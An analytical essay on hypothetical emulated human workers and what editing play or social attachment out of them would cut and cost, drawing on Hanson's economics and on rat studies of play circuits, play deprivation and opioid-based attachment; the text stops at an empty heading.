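# Removing play and social attachment from emulated workers: what the edit would cut, gain and cost

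## Emulated workers and what it would mean to edit play or attachment out of them

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Economists and philosophers are interested in the idea because an emulation would be a mind stored as a file. It could hold a job, and whoever controlled the file could copy, store and change it. An employer with that power might consider the hours an emulation spent joking with colleagues or missing its family wasted. Pruning is a lasting edit that removes or greatly weakens a capacity such as play or social attachment. The editor is whoever can make the edit and decides whether to make it based on the emulation's output. This could be an employer, an owner or a firm that supplies workers.

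*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation by what happens inside the model. A simulation matches its original's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causal processes that produced them in the brain. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Because an emulation that laughs at a joke does so through the same circuits as the person it copies, what happens to an animal when its play circuits fail is much stronger evidence about the effects of editing play out of an emulation than out of a chatbot.

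The technology is a long way from human scale. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Complete maps exist only for small animals. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the largest, which covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly and came out in September 2026. When the company Eon Systems claimed earlier that year to have "uploaded" a fly, a rival team used a worm's wiring to make a virtual fly's body walk. Eon's head of engineering conceded to The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that his model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one writer of the 2025 report expects a human brain on a computer within the next few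 decades.

### Emulations as workers

The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest account of an economy staffed by emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that emulations become cheap to make and that markets stay competitive with little regulation, then uses standard economics and social science to work out what follows. In a passage that Anders Sandberg quotes in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the chance of that exact scenario at well under one in a thousand, but expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% regardless.

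Joan, an imagined worker, checks freight contracts for errors. She teases her colleagues, plays the fiddle most evenings, and is close to her sister Alice. If a firm copies Joan's emulation onto blank hardware, there are two Joans, who start with the same memories and habits and then diverge. The firm can train one Joan and copy her a thousand times, which spreads the training cost over all of them. Working copies start from a template, a stored emulation in a chosen state, such as rested and content, so editing the template changes every worker that starts from it.

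Many emulated workers would last a day or less. Hanson uses the term "spurs" for copies that are created at the start of a workday and end or retire by its close. In his scenario, spurs do most of the work, and many of their tasks take about an hour of subjective time. Using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the firm loses whatever the worker might have learned from the task.

Emulations can also run at different speeds. A "kilo-em" lives a thousand times faster than a human, and hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, so an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed. A kilo-em Joan experiences an hour with her fiddle in 3.6 seconds of clock time, but the firm pays about as much for that hour as it would if she ran at human speed.

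That cost matters because her wage is only a little above it. Hanson argues that once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs as emulations, and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds exist, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the rent on hardware and utilities. A human-scale model needs a lot of hardware. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates one to three petabytes of memory and about ten billion billion calculations a second. Hanson's emulations work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, but the firm, or Joan out of her wage, must pay rent for all twenty-four. Owning Joan outright would change this little. Hanson points out that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery, since the owner saves so little by withholding them.

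He also assumes that people will learn to copy brains well before they understand them, so that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulated mind beyond "a limited set of tweaks". An editor could still find tweaks without understanding the brain. Copies would be easy to make, so the editor could alter the strength of some signal slightly differently in each of a thousand Joans, run them all for a day, and keep the version that checked the most contracts. This could raise the day's output, but it would miss any damage that a day of checking contracts does not reveal.

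### What counts as play and as attachment

The everyday word "play" is too loose to guide an edit. Gordon Burghardt, a biologist who studies play across the animal kingdom, set out five criteria, which Hanson quotes in *Play Will Persist*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias:

1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the setting where it occurs. Joan's fiddle earns nothing and feeds nobody.
2. It is voluntary, pleasurable or rewarding in itself. Scales that a teacher forces on her would not count.
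3. It differs in form or timing from its serious counterpart. When Joan calls a colleague an idiot in fun, she does not sound as she would in a quarrel.
4. The animal repeats it during at least some part of its life.
5. It starts when the animal is under little pressure.

The first criterion is the one most likely to interest an employer, but it concerns only the moment of play and leaves open a later benefit. Hanson argues in the same post that a habit with such large downsides for animals must also bring them large gains. The fifth criterion implies that a harsh enough workday suppresses play with no edit at all; Hanson notes that people stop playing for long periods when they are depressed or starving. Play is also narrower than leisure. Joan is not playing when she sleeps or stares out of a virtual window, so removing her capacity for play would not recover those hours.

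Attachment is a lasting bond to a particular individual. Psychologists who follow the British psychoanalyst John Bowlby recognise it by four signs. The person does not treat the partner as interchangeable with others, seeks to be near them, takes comfort from them when troubled, and shows distress when they are apart. Joan's bond with Alice has all of these. For example, when a contract dispute goes badly, she wants comfort from Alice, and a friendly stranger would not be an adequate substitute.

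Social need differs from attachment. It is the drive for company, which grows with isolation and eases with contact, as hunger eases with food. A lonely Joan could meet much of it by chatting to whoever sat at the next desk. An editor might therefore try to cut attachment and keep social need, leaving a Joan who likes company but does not mind whose company it is. An employer who moves copies between teams might prefer her to a Joan with no interest in people.

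### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp gave both capacities a place in a single theory. He held that evolution built into all mammals a set of affective systems, inherited circuits deep in the brain that each produce both an emotional behaviour and its feeling. There are seven on his list, and he wrote their names in capitals to show that he meant brain networks and to keep readers from confusing a part with the whole emotion:

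- SEEKING: eager, curious pursuit of whatever the animal needs
- RAGE: anger, for instance at restraint
- FEAR: the response to danger
- LUST: sexual desire
- CARE: nurture, above all of the young
- PANIC/GRIEF: the pain of separation and loss
- PLAY: the urge to romp and the joy in it

PLAY, CARE and PANIC/GRIEF are relevant to editing play or attachment out of an emulated worker. PANIC/GRIEF makes parting from Alice painful, and CARE makes looking after her rewarding.

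In the interview *Science of the Brain as a Gateway to Understanding Play*, Panksepp (2010) describes his two-step test for an emotional system in the brain. He stimulated one small spot in an animal's brain with an electric current and looked for a coherent emotional behaviour, such as the cry of a lost pup. Then he checked whether the same current worked as a reward or a punishment in learning tasks. If it did, he concluded that the circuit generated a feeling along with the behaviour. This conclusion is open to dispute. Joseph LeDoux and Edmund Rolls, among others, hold that emotional feeling arises only when higher cortical regions register these lower processes.

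The theory would appeal to an editor because it suggests that play and separation distress each have a circuit that could be turned down, but the circuits overlap. Panksepp's student Jeffrey Burgdorf traced the circuit behind the chirps that rats make in play, which he and Panksepp likened to laughter, and found that it closely follows the path of the SEEKING system. That system is presumably also part of what makes Joan curious about an odd clause in a freight contract, so an edit aimed at her jokes might also affect her interest in the work.

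Panksepp's group found that very low doses of opioids altered separation cries in dogs, guinea pigs and chicks, and he came to think of social bonds as something close to an addiction to the brain's own opioids. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that current brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits behave. An emulation without it might have damaged attachments before any editing.

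### Four ways to get a Joan who does not play

An employer who wants Joan to spend less time playing her fiddle and less time with her sister has four options, three of which are edits.

The employer could deny her the chance to play or socialize without editing her mind. Her virtual office would have no fiddle, the message channel would carry only contract business, and calls to Alice would not connect. She would still want to play and to talk to Alice, and might want to more than before. When Panksepp housed young rats alone for a while and then put them back in pairs, they played so eagerly that it startled him, and he compared the effect of deprivation to that of hunger and thirst.

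Dulling the reward changes Joan herself. She picks up the fiddle on the desk and plays, but gets no pleasure from it. She remembers that she used to love it. After a few bars she puts it down and goes back to the contracts.

Suppose instead that the editor removes both the need for contact and the distress of going without it. Joan does not mind when months pass without a word from Alice. When Alice does ring, Joan is pleased and they talk for an hour, but afterwards it does not occur to Joan to ring Alice.

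The most drastic edit removes the ability itself. If Joan lost the ability to play and a colleague jokingly called her an idiot, she would ask what she had got wrong. She would know that people tease one another and could describe it accurately, but she could not tease anyone or recognise when someone was teasing her. If the editor removed her capacity for attachment in the same way, she would still know Alice's birthday and all their childhood quarrels, but she would feel towards Alice as she does towards any polite caller, and she could not grow close to anyone new.

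The firm's output log might not distinguish these four Joans, since none of them plays or calls her sister. They would behave differently on a free afternoon with the fiddle on the table and Alice on the phone.

| What the employer did | Does Joan seek out the fiddle or Alice? | Does she enjoy them when they come? | Did she suffer without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied the opportunity | Yes, perhaps more than before | Yes | Yes |
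| Dulled the reward | At first | Hardly | Probably, since the need is still there |
| Removed the need and its distress | Seldom | Yes | No |
| Removed the ability | No | No | Only if the editor left the need in place |

The last row may involve two separate targets, ability and need. If so, an editor who removed only the ability would leave Joan restless for something she could no longer do.

The same questions apply to experiments on animals. Panksepp's laboratory measured how much rats played by counting pounces and pins (one rat holding another on its back). It could also measure how hard a rat would work for access to play, which is closer to need, and it recorded the high-pitched chirps that Panksepp took as a sign of enjoyment. If a drug lowers the number of pins, the rat may have lost the ability to play, the need for it or the pleasure in it, and the count alone doesn't show which.

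Hanson's limit on tweaks makes some of these options more likely than others. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely, and that reduced inclinations, such as for art, sex or parenting, are more probable. Dulling a reward or lowering a need would be a reduction of this kind, because each weakens a signal the brain already has. Removing the ability to play would mean finding and cutting something that, in Joan's case, involves timing, language and a sense of what other people intend. Denial requires no tweak, and using short-lived copies might prevent most of the distress it would cause. A firm could store a copy of Joan from the morning after an evening of music with Alice, start every day's copies from it, and end them before they had time to miss the music or Alice.

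## How play works in mammals and what it does for the young

Most of what scientists know about how play works comes from young laboratory rats wrestling with each other. Vanderschuren, Achterberg and Trezza (2016), in *The neurobiology of social play and its rewarding value in rats*, caution that this is one form of play in one species, so applying the findings to people needs care. Joan plays by teasing her colleagues and playing the fiddle, not by wrestling. The rat work still matters to anyone considering an edit to her, because researchers have silenced parts of the rats' play circuit and raised young rats without play, then observed the effects.

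### A bout of play-fighting

A bout usually starts when one rat approaches another and tries to touch the nape of its neck with its snout, which researchers call pouncing. At the age when play peaks, the other rat most often responds by rolling onto its back, and the first rat then stands over it, which is called pinning. The rat underneath uses this position to reach for the nape of the rat on top, which prolongs the game. A rat can also twist away with its hind feet still on the ground, which may lead to upright wrestling, or run off, which may start a chase.

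*The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* (Pellis, Pellis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the whole exchange with two juveniles. The attacker reaches for the nape from behind. Before the attacker makes contact, the defender turns to face it, falls onto its side as the attacker pushes forward, and rolls onto its back. From there the defender lunges at the attacker's nape, but the attacker fends it off with a hind foot. Eventually the defender pushes the attacker off, gets to its feet and lunges again, so the two rats have swapped roles.

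Sometimes the rats swap roles because the one with the advantage gives it up voluntarily. Pellis and colleagues distinguish play from real fighting by this turn-taking and by the pleasure both rats take in the game. The targets differ too, since playing rats try to nuzzle the nape and fighting rats try to bite the flanks and rump. An observer can therefore tell that a game has turned into a fight when the aggressor stops reaching for the nape and bites its partner's flanks or rump.

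Play uses moves from fighting and sex, so the players need some way to show that they mean no harm. Playing rats move with a jumpy gait and chirp at around 50 kHz, well above the range of human hearing. Pellis and colleagues think that the chirps can help a pair swap roles and keep a rough game from escalating. Vanderschuren and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the link between the chirps and play is less simple than researchers first assumed, and that nobody has yet settled how much the chirps help to start a game or keep it going.

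Rats begin to play at around 17 days old and have the full set of moves about ten days later, largely regardless of how they were reared. Play peaks in the fourth and fifth weeks of life, declines with puberty, and continues at a lower level in adults.

### Measuring play and the need for it

In the usual test, a researcher lets two rats get used to an arena, keeps each of them alone for a while to make them keener to play, and then puts them together for 5 to 20 minutes. An observer counts pounces, which indicate how eager a rat is to start a game, and pins, which indicate that the game got going. Pellis and colleagues criticise this method because the experimenter chooses the partner. Rats that live in groups have favourite partners and will cross the enclosure to play with them. A treatment could destroy a rat's ability to tell one partner from another without changing how often it pounces.

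Other tests measure how much a rat values play. In place conditioning, a rat meets a playful partner in one of two distinctive chambers, and spends time in the other chamber alone or with a partner that a drug has made unplayful. Later the researcher lets the rat move freely between the empty chambers. Vanderschuren and colleagues found that rats that played more during training later spent more time in the chamber where they had played, with a correlation of 0.66 for pins and 0.73 for pounces. The amount of sniffing and grooming did not predict this preference. Being pinned predicted it about as well as pinning did, so a rat does not have to start the game or win it to find it rewarding. The sample was small (n = 10), but the result suggests that rats value play itself and not just company.

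Rats will also work for play. Achterberg, Biemans and Vanderschuren (2024), in *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, used a cage in which pressing a lever opens a door to a playmate for one minute. The number of presses required rises with each opening, from one to two, four, six, nine and so on, until the rat gives up. The largest number it completes is a measure of its motivation that does not depend on how skilfully it wrestles.

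The surge of play that Panksepp saw in rats after time alone builds up quickly. According to Vanderschuren and colleagues, three and a half hours of isolation produces half of the maximum increase. However, isolation deprives a rat of all company, so the surge could come from a need for company rather than a need to play.

*Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that helps to separate play from other social contact. Some young rats lived alone. Others lived in pairs, divided by a clear plastic wall with holes in it, so they could see, hear, smell and touch each other but not wrestle. After a week, each rat spent ten minutes with a normally housed rat of its own age and sex. Males from behind the wall made an average of 28.6 playful moves, almost as many as the 31.9 made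 by males that had lived alone. Females from behind the wall made 12.7, compared with 29.0 for females that had lived alone.

Company through a wall appeared to satisfy much of the females' wish to play but almost none of the males'. The difference between the sexes was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it may be due to chance. If the male result holds up, play is a separate need from company, and an employer who banned games but allowed conversation would leave some workers still wanting to play.

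The need for play may be several needs. Pellis and Iwaniuk (2004), in *Evolving a Playful Brain*, ask whether wrestling with others, playing with objects and romping alone all draw on one motivation. Most of the evidence suggests that they do not. In a troop of captive otters, play with objects rose before the afternoon feed and social play rose after it. Among children aged three to five, how much a child played alone did not predict how much it played with others. In marmosets, drugs that act on the opioid system changed social play but not play with objects or solitary romping. Some observations do suggest a shared motivation. For instance, a young coyote that failed to get its littermates to play chased its own tail instead.

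I find the case for separate motivations more convincing. If it is right, editing out Joan's taste for teasing might leave her love of the fiddle intact, but playing it in the evenings might do little to make up for an office without jokes.

### The brain circuit

Panksepp and his colleagues removed the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, from rats shortly after birth, and reported in 1994 that the rats still played as juveniles. Pellis and colleagues conclude from such work that a rat without a cortex has the full set of playful moves, and that its play rises and falls at the usual ages. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, lets a rat adjust its play to what its partner is doing and to who its partner is.

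The drive to play must therefore come from deeper in the brain. *In search of the neurobiological substrates for social playfulness in mammalian brains* (Siviy and Panksepp, 2011) proposes a core circuit through the intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus (a relay centre in the middle of the brain), the striatum (which helps to select and drive actions) and the frontal cortex. The paper also lists other areas that may interact with this circuit, including the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray. Play survives without the frontal cortex, but the cortex could still belong to the circuit if it shapes how the rat plays while deeper structures start the game.

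The periaqueductal gray is a region of the midbrain that helps control calls, attack and escape, all of which have playful versions. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat*, recorded from 85 nerve cells there in five young rats while a person tickled them or let them chase a hand around the arena. Of the 82 cells recorded during the chase, 41 became more active, 10 became less active and 31 did not change.

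Gloveli and colleagues looked for cells that responded to both tickling and chasing. Tickling involves strong touch and little movement by the rat, while chasing involves a lot of movement and no touch. A cell that fires strongly in both is therefore more likely to be tracking playfulness than touch or movement. They found 16 such cells, mostly in the lateral column, one of four columns that run along the region.

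They then tickled some of the rats on a raised platform under bright light, which makes rats anxious and suppresses play. The rats chirped far less, and the typical firing rate of the cells that responded strongly to play fell from 11.1 to 9.2 spikes a second. This drop suggests that the cells were not merely tracking arousal, since anxious rats are generally more aroused.

Recordings alone cannot show that play depends on these cells, so the team also injected muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells, into the periaqueductal gray of four rats. The rats chirped less when tickled and joined in less with the chase. They could still call, since tickling the belly, the strongest stimulus, still produced chirps, though fewer than before. The team therefore describes the effect as a loss of ticklishness and of the desire to play. Injections of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, had a similar effect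 in six more rats but also disturbed their movements.

In the most precise of these experiments, the team gave cells in the lateral column a protein that silences them under light, and delivered the light through an optical fibre. The rats played less with each other while the light was on. The same light had no effect on control rats without the protein.

Gloveli and colleagues conclude that the lateral columns are "decisive for play and laughter". I think this is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports. The light experiment on social play used three rats, and the overall test of whether light affected the two groups differently was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.089), although a follow-up comparison was (p = 0.016). The agreement between the recordings, the two drugs and the light is stronger support. It makes a good case that the periaqueductal gray is necessary for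 normal play, and a more tentative case for the lateral column in particular.

The lateral column is a small region that also helps to control attack and escape, so it isn't a switch for Joan's playfulness alone. The lidocaine results show how easily a crude intervention there affects other behaviour. The shutdowns in rats were also temporary, and an editor would need to know how an animal behaves after months without the region.

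### The chemistry

Several chemical systems influence this circuit. Vanderschuren and colleagues review where each of the main ones acts:

- Opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, act on play mainly in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum that is important for reward.
- Dopamine acts in the same place and matters most for motivation. Pellis and colleagues report that drugs that change dopamine signalling change how hard a rat will work to reach a playmate.
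- Endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, act through the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in emotional learning.
- Noradrenaline, which is involved in alertness, acts through the basolateral amygdala, the habenula and the prefrontal cortex.

Opioids seem to have more to do with how rewarding play is, and dopamine with how much the animal wants it. If so, Joan's employer could weaken the opioid signal to make playing the fiddle less rewarding, or weaken the dopamine signal to make her less eager to pick it up. The division is rough, and researchers have not yet worked out which circuits lie behind which playful actions.

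None of these chemicals is specific to play. Siviy and Panksepp note that noradrenaline and serotonin affect all kinds of behaviour, and that the dopamine pathways take part in every kind of seeking. Stimulant drugs that raise dopamine and noradrenaline can suppress play, so more of a chemical does not always mean more play. To reduce Joan's joking without reducing her curiosity about contracts, an editor would have to change how particular cells respond to a chemical, and would need a much more detailed map of the circuit than anyone has now.

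### What young rats lose when they cannot play

Marquardt and colleagues cite an estimate that juvenile animals can spend more than 20% of their time playing. Researchers have raised rats without play to try to find out what young animals gain from it.

In the older experiments, researchers usually prevented play by isolating young rats completely during the weeks when play peaks. Vanderschuren and colleagues summarise the results. When a previously isolated rat entered the territory of an aggressive resident, it provoked more aggression than other rats did, suffered more injuries and took longer to adopt a submissive posture. Afterwards it explored the winner's territory instead of keeping out of the way. It was also slower to adapt when the rules of a task changed, for example when it had learned that one choice earned food and the experimenter switched the reward to the other. However,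 with enough training, or under the standard conditions of a task, these rats performed as well as others.

This pattern has led several researchers to propose that play prepares animals for the unexpected. A young rat at play repeatedly loses its balance or ends up underneath its partner, and has to recover. It learns to combine its behaviours in new ways when little is at stake, and can draw on that experience in a real emergency. If the same is true of people, Joan's childhood games did little to help her check a standard contract, but more to help her cope when a port closes and that contract no longer applies.

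The experiments are seriously flawed, though, because a rat that lives alone misses grooming, warmth and the sight and sound of other rats as well as play, and the isolation itself is stressful. Marquardt and colleagues add that many researchers kept their rats alone until the day of testing, so the results could reflect recent loneliness instead of a childhood without play. They also note that most researchers studied only one sex, usually males.

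In their own experiments, the team used the perforated wall to block play among 196 rats while allowing other kinds of contact. Some rats lived behind the wall or alone from day 26 to 40 of life, and others from day 21 to 45. The team then returned them to ordinary shared cages and tested them over the following weeks and months.

The clearest effect was on male sexual behaviour. After the shorter deprivation, males mounted females at a lower rate. After the longer one, about 40% did not ejaculate in either of two tests, compared with 12.5% of normally housed males. Males from behind the wall did about as badly as males that had lived alone, so Marquardt's team attributes the deficit to lack of play rather than lack of company. Female sexual behaviour showed no such effect.

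As adults, males that had not played were also more aggressive towards intruders. The difference from normal males was clear for those that had lived alone (p = 0.005) but borderline for those that had lived behind the wall (p = 0.056), with ten rats in each group. The evidence that play in particular restrains aggression is therefore weaker than the evidence that it affects sexual behaviour. The team did not run this test on females, so the claim that females were unharmed does not cover aggression.

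One experiment did find an effect in both sexes. A rat could push a lever to free its cagemate from a small box into which cool water was dripping. Rats living behind the wall at the time took longer than normal rats to do this over the first six days of testing, but had caught up by the second six. Each group had only four or five rats. The researchers suggest that rats without play are worse at reading others' distress signals, and that practice can make up for this.

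Male rats that had never played were more aggressive, which counts against the idea that play is simply rehearsal for fighting. If it were, they should have been poorer fighters or less inclined to fight. Marquardt's team suggests that young rats instead learn through play how to respond to each other, including how to read the other animal and when to back off. A rat that has not learned this may be unable to calm a confrontation once it has started.

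### Reasons to doubt that play is essential

The same study contains a good deal of evidence that rats can do without play. Deprivation had no lasting effect on anxiety, object memory, recognition of other rats or preference for the opposite sex. Besides depriving the rats of play, the wall kept them from grooming each other properly and halved their living space.

Achterberg and colleagues used a similar wall from day 21 to day 42 and found modest effects. They were mainly interested in rats that lacked the gene neurexin-1α, which researchers have linked to autism and schizophrenia, and expected a childhood without play to worsen the effects of the missing gene. It did not, and these rats' unusual tendency to mount their playmates almost disappeared. Deprived rats played as much as other rats in adolescence, and the team found no reliable difference in adult play. However, deprived rats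 spent more time sniffing and grooming other rats in adulthood, and less time investigating the anogenital area.

The null result on adult play deserves some caution, because a study this small could easily miss a real change. Among males with a normal gene, deprived pairs averaged about 26 pounces in a test and other pairs averaged 13, but each group had only five or six pairs and the scores varied widely.

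The two teams' results also disagree with each other on several points.

| Measure after a youth without play | Marquardt and colleagues, wall on days 26–40 | Marquardt and colleagues, wall on days 21–45 | Achterberg and colleagues, wall on days 21–42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in an unfamiliar rat | Higher in males only | No change | Lower |
| General activity | No change | Higher in both sexes | No change |
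| Aggressive behaviour | Not tested | Higher in males, borderline | No clear change in boxing or kicking |

Marquardt's team suggests there may be two sensitive periods with opposite effects on sociability, which would cancel out when the deprivation covers both. That would explain their results, but it does not obviously explain why Achterberg and colleagues found reduced interest over nearly the same span of days. The simpler explanation is that the effect on sociability is small and depends on details of the test, so I would not rely on that effect.

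Achterberg's team instead argues that its findings were modest because its tests were too easy. The rats met unthreatening strangers in a familiar arena. Earlier studies had found the largest deficits when deprived rats faced an aggressive opponent, and work from the team's own laboratory, including a study led by Bijlsma, had found lasting deficits in executive functions, the mental abilities that let an animal plan, hold back an impulse and change course. The explanation is plausible, and it fits the older finding that deprived rats manage well until something unexpected happens. It is also convenient, because a researcher can always say that a harder test would have found the damage. Testing the same rats, deprived only of play, in both easy and threatening encounters would help settle the matter.

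Comparisons between species give another reason for doubt. Groups of mammals with larger brains tend to play more, and some scientists have inferred that play helps to build the brain. Pellis and Iwaniuk report that the relationship weakens across families of mammals and disappears across individual species. Some rodents never play, yet they grow into functioning adults. Play might therefore be important for development in species that evolved to rely on it, such as rats and presumably humans, without being necessary for every mammal's brain.

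I think the evidence suggests that young male rats that cannot play grow up with poorer sexual behaviour. There are weaker signs that rats of either sex deprived of play cope less well with other animals in difficult situations. The evidence does not show that a rat without play grows up broadly impaired.

### Play in adults

Joan was an adult when the firm scanned her, so an editor mainly needs to know what play does for adults. Every deprivation experiment described above took play away from juveniles, whose brains were still developing. Joan's brain has already had whatever benefit it was going to get from her childhood games, and removing her capacity for play now would not undo that. An editor could reasonably say that the best evidence for the value of play does not apply to her.

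Adult rats still play. When Achterberg and colleagues put pairs of ordinary eleven-week-old rats together for fifteen minutes after a day alone, the males averaged 13 pounces and the females about 23. But adults appear to need play less than young rats do. Vanderschuren and colleagues describe a place-conditioning experiment in which adolescent rats came to prefer a chamber where they had met a partner, even if they lived in a group. Adult rats did so only if they had been living alone, so adults with enough company may gain little from extra play.

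There are still two reasons to think that an edit could harm an adult. The first is that adults also use the brain systems involved in play for other purposes. According to Pellis and colleagues, part of the prefrontal cortex helps rats coordinate their movements with a partner's, both in youth and in adulthood, and in ordinary social encounters as well as in play. When Joan teases a colleague, she watches his face, stops if he looks hurt, and lets him have the last word. She probably uses much the same skills to judge how far she can push a shipping agent over a disputed fee. An edit that removed her ability to play could damage those skills, though one that only reduced her wish to play would be less likely to.

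The other reason is that the adult prefrontal cortex continues to change with experience. Kolb and Gibb (2015), in *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats*, describe it as extremely plastic. Female rats that lived for three and a half months in a complex environment, with more to do than in a standard cage, had more dendritic spines there, the small outgrowths where nerve cells receive signals. Male rats that spent 16 days in such an environment had fewer. Complex housing involves much more than play, and the opposite results show that the direction of any change would be hard to predict. But a Joan who worked for subjective years without play might slowly become a different worker from the one the firm edited. A copy that lasts a day would not run long enough for this to matter much.

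For adult humans the evidence is more indirect. Brain-imaging studies cited by Gloveli and colleagues implicate the periaqueductal gray in ticklish laughter, so people probably share at least part of the rat's circuit. Vanderschuren and colleagues suggest that, apart from any long-term benefit, animals play because they enjoy it and because it helps them form and maintain social bonds. Both reasons apply to Joan at any age. If she stopped joking with her colleagues for a day, she would lose some fun and they would probably not think less of her. If she stopped for good, her friendships at work might weaken, and she would have fewer chances to practise reading other people. None of the experiments described here removed play from a grown animal that had enjoyed it in youth, so we can only guess how much she would lose by stopping for good.

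## How social attachment works and what its absence does

Researchers know more about adults who lose someone they are attached to than about adults who stop playing, because many adults lose a parent, a partner or a friend. Almost all of this evidence concerns people and animals who could still miss whoever was gone. Joan would grieve if her sister Alice died, because her attachment would outlast Alice, but she would feel little if an editor had removed that attachment first. Studies of loss therefore show what attachment does for an adult, and only indirectly what an adult would be like without it.

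### The parts of a bond

Joan's bond with Alice involves several processes that an editor might try to change one at a time. An employer would probably also consider caregiving and social need, which are not part of the definition of attachment but affect how much time Joan spends on other people.

| Process | How it shows in Joan | How researchers measure it in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from contact | She enjoys an hour with Alice | Whether the animal returns to a place where it had company |
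| Preference for a partner | She wants Alice, and a pleasant stranger will not do | Time spent with a partner when a stranger is also available |
| Separation distress | She is upset when the firm cuts off Alice's calls | Cries or calls after separation |
| Caregiving | She stops work when Alice falls ill | How quickly a mother gathers up scattered young |
| Social need | After a day alone she wants to talk to anybody | How eagerly the animal seeks company after isolation |

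Some animals have only part of this set. House mice seek company and look after their young, but they do not form lasting bonds with a mate. This gives an editor some reason to hope that Joan would stay sociable if her preference for Alice were removed.

*Toward a radically embodied neuroscience of attachment and relationships* describes separation distress as a phase of protest, in which a young animal calls out, followed by one of despair, in which it goes quiet. When a rat pup is briefly alone, its heart rate and stress hormones rise. If the isolation continues, its heart rate and growth enzyme levels fall. Experimenters have reduced or prevented particular effects by giving the pup something as warm or soft as its mother. It seems that the mother regulates several of the pup's bodily functions at once, and that a substitute can take over some of them.

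Caregiving appears to have circuitry of its own. In 2014 a Harvard team led by Catherine Dulac identified a group of cells in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus, that controls parental behaviour in mice. When the team stimulated these cells in virgin males, which often attack pups, the males groomed the pups instead. Løseth, Eikemo and Leknes add in *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis* (2024) that animals under no particular strain care for their young without relying on the brain's main opioid receptor, the mu receptor. If the same is true of people, weakening Joan's opioid signal might reduce her pleasure in Alice's company without making her less willing to nurse Alice through an illness.

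### The opioid account of attachment

In the early 1970s scientists discovered the brain receptors that morphine acts on. The brain's own opioids act on the same receptors, and Panksepp guessed that social bonds depended on them. His group tested the idea in the low-dose experiments on separation cries, and reported in 1978 that opiates quietened the cries.

Morphine is a sedative, so a drugged puppy might cry less only because it is sleepy. Panksepp pointed out that his group had used doses as low as 0.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but drugs that block opioid receptors provide stronger evidence against this explanation. *Emotional pain in non-human mammals* reports that low doses of morphine cut the calls of isolated infant guinea pigs to about 6% of the usual rate, while the blocker naloxone raised them by 52%, an increase that sedation cannot explain. *State-dependent μ-opioid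 modulation of social motivation* lists similar effects in puppies, rat pups, chicks and infant rhesus monkeys.

These experiments show what drugs do, and the brain's own opioids might act differently. Panksepp's student Barbara Herman found that electrically stimulating certain spots in guinea pigs' brains changed how readily the animals cried, and that naloxone blocked the change, which suggests that the stimulation had released the animals' own opioids. Company seems to work through the same system. Rat pups call less when they have company, and *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation* describes an experiment in which naltrexone, another blocker, abolished this effect.

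The theory that grew out of this work develops Panksepp's comparison of bonds with addiction. Pleasant contact releases opioids, and the pleasure draws the animal back to its companion. When the companion leaves, opioid activity drops and the animal feels something like a drug user's withdrawal. An opioid drug can then substitute for the missing companion. His group's first paper on the subject ended by proposing that people may turn to opiates partly to dull the pain of losing their social ties. Panksepp recalls that two reviewers for the journal *Science* accepted the paper, but the editor found this suggestion "too hot to handle" and rejected it.

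Some evidence from people fits this idea. *Testing a Neuro-Evolutionary Theory of Social Bonds and Addiction* compared two groups of people with a history of opiate addiction, one abstaining and the other taking methadone, a synthetic opioid. Those on methadone reported less anxiety about their attachments, but were less comfortable with closeness and less inclined to stay near the people they were attached to. The groups were not randomly assigned, and the abstainers were living in residential treatment, so the drug may not explain the difference. Løseth and colleagues mention another suggestive case, in which drug deaths, mainly from opioids, rose in Norway and the United States after the lockdowns of 2020, while Sweden, which had no lockdown, saw no similar rise. The pandemic also disrupted treatment and the supply of drugs, so loneliness is only one possible cause.

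The comparison with addiction is weaker for attachment to particular individuals, because a friendly stranger cannot replace Alice the way one dose of heroin can replace another. The opioid account is better at explaining why company is pleasant and losing it hurts than why the company has to be Alice's. Opioids may still play some part in the preference. *Opioids and social bonding* (Inagaki, Ray and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which newborn lambs preferred their mother to an unknown ewe, but lambs on naltrexone did not.

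Blocking opioids can make animals seek either less company or more. Løseth and colleagues think the effect depends on the animal's state. When an animal is comfortable, opioids make attractive company more rewarding, so a blocker reduces its interest. When an animal is distressed by isolation, opioids ease the distress, so a blocker makes it seek comfort more urgently. If Joan's employer weakened her opioid signal to shorten her evenings with Alice, Joan might enjoy those evenings less and miss Alice more on days when they could not talk.

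### Blocking opioids in people

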